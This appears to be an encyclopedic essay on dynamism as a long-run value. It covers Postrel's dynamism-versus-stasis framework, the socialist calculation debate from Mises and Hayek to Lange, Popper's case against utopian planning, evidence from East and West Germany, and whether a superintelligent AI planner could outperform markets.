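# Dynamism as a value for the long-run future

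## What does dynamism mean, and how does it differ from stasis and central planning?

Dynamism is a condition of society in which many independent people and groups are free to try new things, learn from the results and adjust, with no outcome fixed in advance. The American journalist Virginia Postrel gave the word this meaning in *The Future and Its Enemies*, her 1998 book about American politics. Philosophers who think about the coming centuries and millennia ask whether people now should try to keep the future open in this way, and whether that aim deserves a place beside keeping humanity alive. Supporters argue that nobody knows enough to choose the right future beforehand. Critics reply that an open society may wear people out, destroy itself with its own inventions, or never settle on any of the best futures.

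Postrel defined dynamism as "evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation", which is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word because change alone does not qualify. She called the opposite condition stasis. In her summary of the book, she describes a static society as controlled and uniform, changing only when a central authority gives permission. She called people who want such a society "stasists" and people who want an open one "dynamists".

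Stasists come in two kinds. Reactionaries value stability, and want to bring back a real or imagined past and keep it unchanged. The British environmentalist Edward Goldsmith, for instance, admired Stone Age peoples because they had chipped flint in the same way for some 200,000 years. Technocrats value control, and are happy with progress as long as experts plan its course. One of Postrel's examples is a petrol-rationing plan that American officials were drafting in 1974, which would have limited drivers to 41 gallons a month, or to 37 in cities with fair public transport and 33 in cities with good public transport.

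Neither kind belongs to the left or to the right. Postrel opens her first chapter with a 1995 television debate between the conservative Pat Buchanan and the anti-technology campaigner Jeremy Rifkin. The producers had cast them as opponents, but they agreed about nearly everything. Postrel argues that reactionaries rarely win elections on their full programme but seldom need to, because anyone who wants to stop a change can use the boards, licences and reviews that technocrats build to steer change.

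### Five kinds of rule

An open society still has many rules, and Postrel's theory is most exact about which ones it needs. She lists five characteristics of these rules in *The Bonds of Life*, her chapter on rules adapted for Reason, the libertarian magazine she edited at the time.

Dynamist rules let people act on what they know, alone or in groups. When the British hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state required him to pass a test in finger waving, reverse pincurling and other techniques that, he said, nobody had used since the silent films. He refused to take it and eventually got the regulators to promise to change it. The officials thought the test was sensible, but they could not know what Sassoon and his customers knew about hair. This is a small example of the economist Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning, that planners lack the knowledge held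 by the people they plan for.

The rules also apply to simple, generic units that people can combine as they like. A shipping container looks the same whether it holds chainsaws or Barbie dolls, so it can pass from train to truck to ship without being unpacked. The internet's basic protocols, TCP and IP, similarly carry packets of data whatever they contain, and people later used the network for things its designers had never imagined. Postrel thinks traditional contract law works like this too, because it applies to two parties, A and B, whatever their class, race or sex.

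A third characteristic is that people can make lasting commitments that others will believe and a court will enforce. Without the ability to rely on one another, people would get little use from all this fluidity. The economist Hernando de Soto, who studied business in the poor districts of Lima, imagined starting a button factory there with a friend. De Soto has the machine and the skill, the friend knows the buyers, and they agree to split the proceeds 60 to 40. But neither can hold the other to the bargain, so the friend goes into business with a relative, whom he can trust but who makes worse buttons.

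Such rules also protect criticism, competition and feedback, and criticism can take the form of an example. In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a 1,000-ton press in two hours, half the time Toyota needed. Toyota's engineers beat Volkswagen's time after six months of work and eventually cut their own to three minutes. American carmakers, who would otherwise have thought this impossible, then had to rethink their own factories. Postrel adds the condition that nobody may run an experiment while sheltered from its failure.

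Her fifth characteristic is that general rules should provide a framework within which people can create more specific, competing sets of rules. The law of property and contract changes slowly, while each university writes its own rules. Bob Jones University can be fundamentalist and Berkeley freewheeling, and Princeton can require a senior thesis while Northeastern requires a period of paid work. These specific rules can be as strict as their makers want, as long as students and teachers can leave.

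Nested rules can also develop outside markets. In the 1970s, overfishing and sometimes violent quarrels threatened the fishery at Alanya, in Turkey. Postrel, drawing on political scientist Elinor Ostrom, recounts in Reason that members of the local cooperative spent more than ten years trying different ways to share the fishing spots. They settled on a rota that fishers could enforce themselves, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the boat whose turn it was. National law let cooperatives make such arrangements without prescribing the result. Ostrom doubted that officials could have written the rota without going out to fish.

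### Who may start a change?

Postrel uses "stasis" for both the unchanging village and the government's master plan. David Gordon, one of her harshest critics, accused her of playing on two meanings of "control" in The Mises Review's *The Future and Its Enemies, by Virginia Postrel* (1999). He pointed out that someone who wants central planning of science need not oppose radical innovation, but wants a central body to decide which innovations to pursue. Postrel may still argue that such a body would stifle invention in practice, but calling central planning "stasis" does not establish this.

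Gordon is right about this, and the remedy is to replace Postrel's single question with two: does the way of life keep changing, and who may start a change without permission?

| | Only an authority may start a change | Anyone may start a change |
|---|---|---|
| **The way of life stays much the same** | A fixed hierarchy, such as the city in Plato's *Laws* | A custom-bound village |
| **The way of life keeps changing** | A five-year plan | An open society |

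Plato's *Laws* describes a city of exactly 5,040 households. The dialogue's chief speaker admires the Egyptians for having kept the same patterns in painting and music for ten thousand years, and he wants even children's games to stay the same. Citizens under forty may not travel abroad. The city sends a few older observers to study other peoples, but a council judges whether anything they report is worth adopting.

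The village has no guard, and nobody there needs a licence to plant a strange crop or marry an outsider. Hardly anybody does, though, because the neighbours would disapprove and the old way has always worked. This is the least stable of the four cases. If the disapproval grows strong enough to amount to a veto, the village becomes more like the fixed hierarchy. If it eases, the village's traditions start to change. Postrel describes how Maya women in Guatemala, having seen how other villages dress, now mix styles that once marked a single place and add machine-made pieces, yet still look distinctly Maya.

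Central planning, unlike stasis, can bring rapid change. The first Soviet five-year plan, begun in 1928, pushed most peasant households into collective farms within a few years and built the steel city of Magnitogorsk on nearly empty steppe. Few societies have changed faster. But the state had chosen the direction, and peasants who thought the new farms had failed could not return to the old ones or try a third kind without its permission. Although society changed a great deal over time, it had little variety at any one moment, so people had few alternatives to compare and no authority to choose between them.

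Postrel knew that planners like change. She borrowed the historian John Jordan's phrase "kinetic change made stable" to describe what American technocrats had promised since the early twentieth century. Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies*, a 2024 reappraisal, explains that a stasist may therefore want growth, as long as it follows a known and predictable path. Her "stasis" thus covers everything in the left-hand column of the table and, where custom is strict, the village too. Central planning is narrower, because it requires one authority to decide ends and means for everyone and direct change towards them. Objections to stillness, such as the complaint that Plato's city would be dull, are therefore not objections to central planning of the kind that built Magnitogorsk.

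In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), H. G. Wells complained that earlier writers had imagined perfect and finished states. He demanded that a modern utopia be "not static but kinetic", a stage on a long climb, and he wanted it to leave room for individual initiative. But his own utopia is a single World State that owns all the land, keeps a card index in Paris of every living person, and leaves government to a self-disciplined order he called the samurai. It is unclear how far its people could start something the samurai disliked. A kinetic society may therefore be either dynamic or centrally planned.

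### Growth, speed, markets and plans

People most often confuse dynamism with economic growth, but either can exist without the other. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Earlier economists had dreaded the "stationary state", in which capital and population stop growing, but Mill rather liked the prospect. He thought it would leave as much room as ever for moral and social progress and for improving what he called the Art of Living, which was more likely to improve once people were no longer preoccupied with getting ahead. He expected machines to keep improving, but to shorten the working day instead of increasing wealth.

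A society like Mill's could pass all five of Postrel's tests, though it might find some of them harder. Where the total is fixed, each new venture has to take its land and labour from an old one, so the people who lose by it have more reason to object. Postrel firmly supports growth. She told Geoff Kabaservice (2025), in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, that a good society is not zero-sum and that more is better than less. But her definition of dynamism doesn't require either view, and her own book describes the opposite case, people who want growth without dynamism. Buchanan and the businessman Ross Perot, she wrote, would have liked more growth but disliked restructuring. Perot complained in 1992 that IBM and General Motors were shrinking when they ought to be expanding.

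Acceleration means faster change, which an authority can bring about without dynamism. In 1984 the politician Newt Gingrich, worried that the personal-computer boom had no coherent direction, praised Minitel, the network of terminals run by the French state telephone company. Postrel objected that Minitel's rigidity later held back the internet in France. "American dynamism" is now a slogan of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and as Postrel explained to Kabaservice, it stands for technology that serves national security and law enforcement. A country could have a lot of this technology while most of its people were no freer to try new things. Postrel's theory also sets no target for the pace of change, so a society whose people are free to change their lives but mostly choose not to would still be dynamic, even though it changed slowly.

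Two of Postrel's five characteristics of dynamism need a working state, so dynamism is not simply laissez-faire, although she partly invites that reading because most of the people she criticizes are regulators. De Soto objects to too much law when he reports that it took 289 days and 11 permits to open a small garment workshop legally in Peru, but his button factory example is a complaint about too little. Criticism also needs protection from private force. In the segregated American South, the authorities let violence silence people who broke the racial rules, which kept society static as effectively as a statute. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whom Postrel quotes with approval, thought it essential to capitalism that investors lack the economic or political power to stop others from proving them wrong. A firm with that power would fail his test even if no government were involved.

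In a 2022 interview with The Dispatch, *Does the Future Face New Enemies?*, Postrel said she regretted not having separated dynamism from libertarianism at greater length, and noted that her book takes no general view on redistribution or intellectual property. She has also said that she is not an anarchist and never wanted to destroy the state. The political scientist James Ceaser had already distinguished her view from libertarianism in the Washington Examiner's *Forward to the Future*. He wrote that libertarians treat individual liberty as the highest end, while for Postrel it seems to be mainly a means, justified by progress.

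People and organizations make plans in a dynamic society, too. McDonald's wants its menus to be the same everywhere, and a basketball coach may insist on one set of plays. Postrel objects to neither, because the customer can eat elsewhere and the player can change teams. She told Aaron Ross Powell in *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies?* that people went wrong when they saw how much large firms like U.S. Steel or General Motors could achieve by planning and concluded that somebody should run the whole society the same way.

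Disneyland shows how planning in a dynamic society differs from central planning. Walt Disney planned the park in such detail that the novelist Ray Bradbury, impressed, suggested he run for mayor of Los Angeles. But visitors constantly tested Disney's plans. One ride, Autopia, was supposed to teach children the rules of the road, but they smashed all but six of its 36 cars, and the company rebuilt it so that the cars stayed in their lanes. People who disliked Disney's vision of the future could also stay away from the park, whereas residents of Los Angeles could not have avoided his plans for the city if he had been mayor. Since people plan in both dynamic and centrally planned societies, we can distinguish the two only by asking who plans for whom and whether the people affected can refuse.

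### Is the division too crude?

Most of the hostile reviewers objected that the world does not split into two camps. Kirkus Reviews (1998) thought Postrel had a point but questioned whether anything so complex could divide so neatly, noting that she had labelled practically all current social criticism stasist. Gordon called it a dumb question whether one favours change as such, since some changes are good and others bad. The philosopher Joshua Hochschild, reviewing two of her books in Kirk Center's *The Substance of Style*, described dynamism as "a creed of dichotomies".

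Hochschild's version goes deepest because he accepts much of Postrel's theory and uses it against her. Postrel prizes tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Hochschild argues that tradition may contain a good deal of it, which would be a reason to hesitate before adopting something new. He also asks why a conservative reaction should count as an attack on the open process, since societies may swing between innovation and conservation and learn partly from the swing back. This seems hard to deny under Postrel's own fourth rule, because people who criticise a new thing or refuse to take part in it are supplying feedback. They leave the dynamic process only when they forbid the new thing to everyone else.

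*Enemies of the Stasis*, a friendlier review from the free-market think tank CEI, questions whether the two camps have fixed members. It argues that people like change when they expect it to serve their deeper values and fear it when they do not. The American left was optimistic about the future while it believed the future belonged to it, and grew wary afterwards. If the review is right, calling someone a dynamist mainly describes whether they expect change to serve their values.

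Postrel has since conceded much of this. She told Powell that the categories are "just a model" and that most people hold elements of all of them. Someone may want to deregulate house-building but regulate medicines tightly, for example. She added that many reviewers wrongly thought she considered all change good, when many changes in an experimental process turn out to be bad ideas. The number of categories has also changed, since her first version, in a 1990 newspaper article, had only dynamism and stasis, with no technocrats. She told Kabaservice that today's "abundance" movement, whose members want government to get more houses and power stations built, would count as dynamist under that scheme. Under her 1998 scheme, the movement's best-known writer, Ezra Klein, is a technocrat, and he has told her that he accepts the label.

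Postrel clarified what she meant by dynamism in May 2022, after the columnist Ross Douthat had applied her term to the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Douthat wrote that a dynamist believes the best society is "always inventing, transforming, doing something new". In *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done*, Postrel called this a good analysis of Musk but added that criticism and competition are also important to dynamism, since not every new idea is a good one. She repeated that the central value is learning. In 2025 she described dynamism as a form of liberalism that centres on learning, whereas other forms centre on justice or freedom.

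This small reservation matters because Douthat's wording would let a single energetic man who remakes an industry embody dynamism, whereas on Postrel's he is one contributor to it, and only while others are free to compete with him and say he is wrong. Douthat also supposed that an extreme dynamist might prefer a monarchy that protects innovation to a democracy that discourages it. But innovators in that monarchy would depend on the monarch's permission, which he could withdraw, so the kingdom would stay in the right-hand column of the table only as long as he chose.

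After these concessions, the dichotomy between dynamism and stasis is a poor way to sort people. It works better for sorting arrangements, because it is fairly clear who may start a change under an arrangement and who may stop one. In Los Angeles, a great many homeowners can block a new building, and Postrel observes that their own grown children now live in Texas because they cannot afford the city. We can see this without deciding whether the homeowners are stasists at heart.

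### Why the long run raises the stakes

Nearly every static arrangement in Postrel's book left people somewhere else to turn. Sassoon could have gone back to London. Russian businesses that did not trust Russian courts wrote contracts for payment in natural gas, to be delivered in Germany and so under German law. Whole civilisations have also recovered by drawing on the outside world. Postrel's book ends with China's decline over several centuries from world leader to backwater, and China has since caught up, largely by using methods and machines that people developed elsewhere while it stood still. Over a long enough future, there may come a time when no place remains outside a static arrangement.

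Lock-in occurs when an arrangement or a set of values becomes fixed for so long that later people cannot change it. A licensing test for hairdressers is a nuisance, but it is not lock-in, because the next legislature can repeal it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term singleton for a world order with one highest decision-maker able to prevent threats to its own position. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a tyranny. It might use its power to keep many ways of life open, but it would have no rival to learn from, and dissatisfied people could not move to a different country outside its control.

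An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. Extinction is the obvious case, but a sufficiently bad lock-in would also qualify, even if everybody were still alive and the economy were growing. Helen Toner considers both risks in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), where she applies Postrel's terms to the debate over artificial intelligence. Freedom to experiment gives some protection against lock-in, in which nobody is allowed to correct a mistake, but it also lets people try things that could cause extinction.

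## Could any central planner know enough, even a superintelligent one?

If one authority could work out the best course for everybody in advance, there would be little reason to let people experiment with dangerous inventions. Economists have disagreed since 1920 about whether any authority could know enough to plan even the production of ordinary goods. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) presents this disagreement as a single century-long argument. The prospect of very capable AI has renewed it.

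### Planning without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owned every factory, machine and field and handed out consumer goods. He granted that citizens could swap their rations, so that cigars would soon have a price in cigarettes, and that planners might know exactly which goods people wanted most. But machines, ore and factory sites would have no prices, because the state owned them all and nobody would buy or sell them.

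Mises asked how such a state would decide whether to build a railway. The line would save resources in carrying some goods, but building it would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour that could have gone elsewhere. Nobody can subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work. With prices, a builder can compare the savings and the costs in money. The planners could still order the line built, but they would be relying on vague estimates and could not tell afterwards whether they had been right.

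He allowed two exceptions. A father running a small household can do without prices because he can watch the whole process. A society in which nothing changed could also do without them, by repeating whatever the market had been doing before the state took over. So the difficulty comes from size and change together, and a long future is likely to have much of both.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with pointing out the problem, but replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the missing prices itself. In Lange's scheme, the board starts with any prices it likes. Managers of state factories must take these prices as given, use the cheapest methods they can find, and expand production until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. If they ask for more steel than there is, the board raises the price, and if steel piles up, the board lowers it. Lange assumed that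 after enough rounds, supply would match demand for everything, as in a textbook market.

This was a good answer to Mises, because it separated prices from private ownership. Friedrich Hayek wrote in *Socialist Calculation* (1940) that economists had by then given up on planning in physical units and on having officials calculate all values directly, which left proposals like Lange's. Hayek doubted that a board could revise prices quickly enough, or set them finely enough for goods that differ by place and quality. He also asked what would make the managers honest. The economist Jacek Kochanowicz explains in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay that Hayek thought the state would need an army of controllers to check whether each manager had chosen the cheapest method, by comparing it with all the alternatives.

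### How a price spreads what people know

Hayek gave his best-known argument five years later, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the choice between one planner and many depends mainly on which arrangement uses more of what people know. Experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts go out of date quickly, and they disappear from official statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality.

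Prices can make use of this scattered knowledge, both the part people could report if asked in time and the tacit part they could not report at all.

Hayek's example was tin, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose three firms together use 100 tonnes a month at £20 a kilo, until a flooded mine cuts the supply to 80. The firms bid against each other and the price rises. At £22, a maker of pewter mugs makes the walls thinner, which saves ten tonnes a month. At £24, a canning company moves some of its products into glass jars and saves another ten. The third firm makes solder, has no good substitute, and would pay £40 if it had to, so it keeps buying the same amount. The firms now want 80 tonnes in total, and the price stops rising. The firms that could most cheaply do without tin have cut back, even though the mug maker may never hear about the flood and nobody has asked the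 canning company how easily it could switch to glass.

The price also depends on how much money each buyer has, so in a different case a rich man who wants tin for mugs might outbid a poor clinic that needs it for equipment. The example refutes the case for a planner who hands out tin by quota, since he must first find out how badly each firm needs it. It does not refute Lange, whose board would see that orders for tin exceeded the supply, raise the price to £24, and get the same result.

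Hayek made his stronger argument against Lange in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He said that nobody would hold a race or an examination if they already knew the winner. Economic theory usually begins with a list of goods and the costs of making them, but people have to discover these through competition. The mug maker may not have known that a thinner mug would hold together until tin became expensive and he tried making one. Before that, he could not have reported the fact to a planning board, because nobody knew it yet. Hayek added that much of a person's skill consists in noticing opportunities, which she cannot do until she can tell from prices what people want.

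In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), the economist Ulrich Witt distinguishes the claim that markets use the knowledge people already have from the claim that they lead people to create new knowledge. The second claim matters more for the long-run future, because nobody yet knows most of what people will know in a thousand years.

In the same lecture, Hayek conceded that if somebody could collect all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire and enter it into a computer, the result would be better than the market's. But he thought there was no known way to do it. He also admitted that no one can measure how well competition works in a particular case, because that would require already knowing what it had failed to find. One can only compare whole societies that use competition with others that do not.

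### Popper and the unpredictable future

The philosopher Karl Popper made a separate argument, which does not depend on prices or markets, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, as it did with printing and nuclear weapons. But we cannot predict by scientific methods what we will know in the future, since anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. So we cannot predict the future course of history, and no plan can set out the whole of it in advance. Popper explicitly applied this argument to machines, saying that no predictor, human or mechanical, could work out its own future results before it reached them.

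People can often foresee that a discovery is coming, as engineers do when they know which problems remain. Popper did not deny that we can make more limited predictions about society. A superintelligent planner might foresee everything human scientists would ever find. But it would then have all that knowledge itself, and the discoveries it could not foresee would be its own.

Popper's argument rules out a fixed blueprint, but not a planner who keeps learning and revises the plan every year. Against that planner he relied on an earlier contrast, from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), between "utopian" and "piecemeal" social engineering. The utopian engineer rebuilds everything to fit a picture of the ideal society, while the piecemeal engineer starts from something that is hurting people now and tries a limited remedy, such as a new kind of insurance or a new tax. If the remedy fails,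 people can see that and undo it. But when a government changes the farms, the factories and the schools all at once and the harvest then collapses, it is very hard to tell which change was to blame. Rebuilding a whole society also upsets many people for a long time, so the rulers learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have told them about a real mistake.

Some reforms do have to happen all at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in 1967, and it could not sensibly have switched one town at a time. But that reform changed only one rule, and its effects were easy to observe.

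In the August 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib use Popper's point to defend democracy. They observe that voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, only to notice that things are going badly and be able to remove the government. An authority that cannot be removed may be willing to learn, but nobody can force it to.

### East and West Germany

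Germany after 1945 comes close to the comparison of whole societies that Hayek asked for. The two halves shared a language, a legal tradition and an industrial past, and their output per person had been similar before the war. West Germany then had a market economy with a large welfare state, while in East Germany a planning commission set targets for mostly state-owned firms. In October 1989 the commission's head, Gerhard Schürer, told the Politburo that East German labour productivity was about 40 per cent below the West's. In official figures for 1991, the year after reunification, output per person in the east was about 43 per cent of the western level. The 1991 figure exaggerates the effect of planning, because many eastern factories had collapsed when they suddenly had to sell their goods for West German marks.

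East German cars fit part of Hayek's argument very well. The Trabant 601 appeared in 1964, and the factory at Zwickau was still making it with much the same two-stroke engine 25 years later. Customers waited more than ten years for one. But the planners knew about the shortage, since anyone could see the queue. Under Lange's rule the board would have raised the price, so East Germany never really tested his scheme. The engineers at Zwickau also designed several more modern cars, but the party leadership turned them down. The knowledge had reached the centre, but nobody else was allowed to put up the money and build the cars.

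There is evidence for Popper's view too. In 1958 the ruling party promised that East Germans would overtake West Germans in consumption by 1961. That year the state had to build the Berlin Wall to keep its workers in, and soon afterwards it abandoned its seven-year plan. In the early 1970s the leadership cut investment in electronics, just as Intel was releasing the first commercial microprocessor, and in 1977 it reversed course with an expensive crash programme. Plenty of western firms also misjudged microprocessors, but their customers could buy from firms that had not.

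However, the two countries differed in much more than planning. The Soviet Union dismantled factories and took reparations from the East on a far larger scale than the western Allies did in their zones, while West Germany received American aid under the Marshall Plan. The East also lost easy access to the Ruhr's coal and steel. About 2.7 million people left the East between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well trained, though they were partly fleeing the system itself. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020) that the two regions already differed before the division, for instance in the size of their working class. The economic historians Albrecht Ritschl and Tamás Vonyó note in *The Roots of Economic Failure* (2014) that, according to recent research, the East did most of its falling behind before 1950, when five-year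 planning had not yet begun.

The early date weakens the case against planning but does not remove it. A country that starts behind can usually grow faster for a while by copying its neighbours, as Italy and Austria did in those decades, and East Germany had forty years to do so. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that a planned economy under a one-party dictatorship does worse than a market democracy. But we cannot tell from it how much of the damage came from the planning and how much from the dictatorship, and we can learn little from it about a planner with far better computers.

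### Would a powerful enough computer settle it?

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange asked his old opponents, "so what's the trouble?" He thought planners could put the economy's equations into an electronic computer and have the right prices in less than a second. He now described the market as a computing device from before electronics. It was slow, he argued, and it overshot, producing business cycles. Each price change also made some groups poorer, so they resisted it. A computer could do the trial and error without anyone losing a job in the meantime.

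Lange also thought planners could use computers to calculate "shadow prices", which show what each resource would be worth if a long-term plan went ahead. No market had ever done this, he argued, because today's prices reflect today's conditions, and a big investment changes those conditions. For example, nobody wanted a television before there was a television industry. Lange admitted that some problems might be too complex for any computer, and he expected consumers to go on buying from shops. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko was less hopeful. He joked that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and consistent plan for a single year, according to Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences and tells the story in his foreword to Mises's essay.

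Computers have improved enormously since, and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued from the 1990s onwards that the calculation is no longer too large. A modern economy has millions of products, but each one needs only a few direct inputs, so the table of what goes into what is almost entirely empty, and a computer can reach a good solution by repeated approximation. In *Information and Economics: A Critique of Hayek*, they also argue that the knowledge is easier to collect than Hayek believed, because firms already keep much of it in parts lists and stock records that a planner could read over a network.

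They are right about many of Hayek's examples from 1945. A website can now list every half-empty ship, for example. But a parts list describes how a firm makes something now, so it would not have included the mug maker's thinner mug. Lange's one-second solution has the same gap, since the computer can solve the equations only after somebody supplies the numbers. Hayek had complained in 1945 that economists who treat all this knowledge as given to a single mind "assume the problem away".

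AI could perhaps fill in the numbers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make this case most carefully, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They model a headquarters and local managers who might each run a café. A manager can do things no contract specifies, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and she will try harder if she can keep more of the reward. If she owns the ovens, she can leave the chain and still earn something from what she has learned. As long as her knowledge stays in her head, the ovens are useless to headquarters without her, so it is better that she own them. This is Hayek's conclusion in mathematical form. But once AI can record what she knows and pass it on, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge and coordinate all the cafés.

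Whether this pays depends on three things. Let λ be the factor by which common direction multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of that return, before any such gain, that she could get on her own. If there are N similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of K of them at once, central ownership is certain to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

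With 21 cafés and an α of one half, if headquarters can follow just seven cafés, central ownership is sure to do better only when common direction makes a manager's effort more than 4.65 times as productive. If AI lets headquarters follow all 21, this threshold falls to 1.55.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite companies that have already used information technology to centralize decisions. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer at headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock.

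These companies show that a centre can take over many local decisions, but not that it can replace a whole economy, because each of them still bought its flour and lorries at market prices and lost customers to rivals when it made mistakes. Mises made the same point about the state-owned firms of his day. He called them an oasis of socialism inside a market society, able to calculate only because the businesses around them supplied prices and improvements to copy. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, has "quibbles" with reasoning from the inside of a firm to command economies. He adds that knowledge could just as well flow outwards from the centre. A café owner whose AI can forecast demand and manage supplies as well as any head office may no longer need the franchise.

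### What an AI planner would still have to find out

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI will be better than people at combining information, but they argue that markets also elicit that information in the first place. A tenant may have no idea how much more she would pay for a quieter flat, but if she is shown two flats at different rents, she will choose one. On a stronger view, which they take from Hayek's 1968 lecture, she had no exact preference until she faced the choice, so even a perfect reading of her mind the day before would not have found one.

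The AI company Thinking Machines similarly argues that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and private to those who gained it through their work (Wall Street Journal, quoted in DBx 2026). The economics blogger DBx concludes that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. This goes too far, since AI, unlike an abacus, can learn from watching what a million shoppers do.

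A planner could elicit a good deal by offering flats at different rents and seeing who takes them, much as online shops test their prices. Consumers in Lange's model were always free to choose. So the argument about eliciting shows that a planner must leave people free as customers, but not yet that it must leave them free as producers. Hayek's argument about discovery is needed to show that, because somebody has to think of the quiet flat before anyone can choose it, and has to back the idea when others think it is bad.

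A superintelligent planner might have more ideas than all of humanity, and it could set up rival teams to try them. But if it funds every team and decides when each must stop, its blind spots affect all of them, and a team like the Zwickau engineers has nowhere else to go. If it lets the teams keep their own resources and carry on against its advice, it has given up central planning. A more intelligent central planner would be wrong less often, but there would still be no one outside its plan to show when it was wrong.

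The planner would also have to deal with other AIs. By the time a superintelligence existed, the economy would differ from that of 1945 or even today, because firms and households would have very capable AI as well. Their systems would be inventing products, rewriting contracts and trying to predict the planner's next move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this among the forces working against centralization. They say that machines multiply the contingencies anyone has to foresee, so better prediction may only keep pace with a less predictable world. But they expect such cases to shrink as AI improves, and they predict much more centralization overall. A planner might escape the difficulty by being far ahead of every other system, or by forbidding other people to have AI. A ban would make society easier to predict by making everyone else less capable, and society would lose whatever they might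 have discovered.

Distance also limits a central planner, however intelligent it is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that rovers on Mars must act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a settlement there would wait over eight years for Earth to answer a question. It could follow general instructions from Earth, but someone there would have to make the decisions.

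### A theorem that proves less than it seems to

Goldstein and Salib suppose that innovation has ended, the problems of information have been solved, and a superintelligent, benevolent AI is ready to plan the economy. Even then, they say, it is not clear that the AI could beat the market. They rely on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. The first is that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto-efficient result, in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The second is that, under certain conditions, markets can reach any such result if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. A planner could at most reach the same result more cheaply.

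The conditions are demanding. For instance, no firm may be large enough to influence prices, and no one may impose costs on others without paying for them. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that no market fully meets these conditions, but reply that AI will make it cheaper to write contracts, detect fraud and measure pollution, which should bring markets closer to meeting them. That may well happen, but the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, there are generally taxes and subsidies that would make everybody better off. A well-informed planner could therefore still improve on any market likely to exist.

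Even where their conditions hold, the theorems show only that an all-knowing planner could not make everyone better off than a perfect market would. Such a planner could still match the market, which is why Lange had been able to use the same kind of theory to defend socialism. Efficiency is also a weak standard, because an economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be efficient. Goldstein and Salib would correct this inequality with lump-sum transfers, which are payments and taxes that people cannot change by behaving differently. To set these fairly, a government would have to know how much each person is able to earn and how much each one needs. People have good reasons to hide both, so the transfers run into the knowledge problem too.

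This argument is also in tension with the one about eliciting. The theorems describe a state in which everyone has already found the best methods and the right prices. Hayek thought it absurd that economists call this "perfect competition", since nobody in it has any reason left to compete. The case against an AI planner is much stronger if it rests instead on the expectation that there will always be more to discover, and on the danger of letting one authority decide which discoveries people may pursue. If innovation did run out, much of that case would no longer hold.

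### Means and ends

All of these arguments are about how to get what people already want. Mises argued that a society can decide without prices that it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil, but then needs prices to find the cheapest way to produce the wine. He also described a waterworks that would spoil a beautiful waterfall. The builder can count the lost tourist spending but not the beauty itself, which might still be a good reason not to build. Mises thought that a market society, a socialist state and Robinson Crusoe all had to make such choices without calculation.

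Hayek regarded it as an advantage of markets that they serve no single ranking of ends, so people who disagree about what matters can still trade. But markets satisfy cruel or empty wishes as efficiently as noble ones, if the customer can pay. Outside influences also shape what people wish for. The philosopher Philipp Koralus warns in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) that AI systems which frame our choices could gradually come to set our priorities too, a kind of "autocomplete for life". A planner with that power could make its plan succeed by changing what people want, and it would then learn very little from their choices beyond what it had put there itself. We can call this a loss only if we have some view of which wants are worth having. John Stuart Mill believed that people could learn this by trial too, through experiments in living, but the economists' arguments don't show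 that he was right.

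## Do experiments in living find better ways to live?

The idea that people can learn by trial what is worth wanting comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill first argues that people should be free to voice any opinion, because nobody is infallible and most opinions hold only part of the truth. In chapter 3 he applies the same reasoning to conduct. Since people can also be wrong about how to live, he wants them to try different "experiments of living", at their own risk and without injuring anyone else, and to judge each way of life by how it turns out.

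Mill thought the young should learn what earlier people had learned, and a custom is some evidence of that. But the people who made the custom may have seen too little of the world or misread what they saw. Even a custom that suited them may not suit somebody else. A rule that the eldest son takes over the farm works well unless the eldest son hates farming. And a person who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in choosing.

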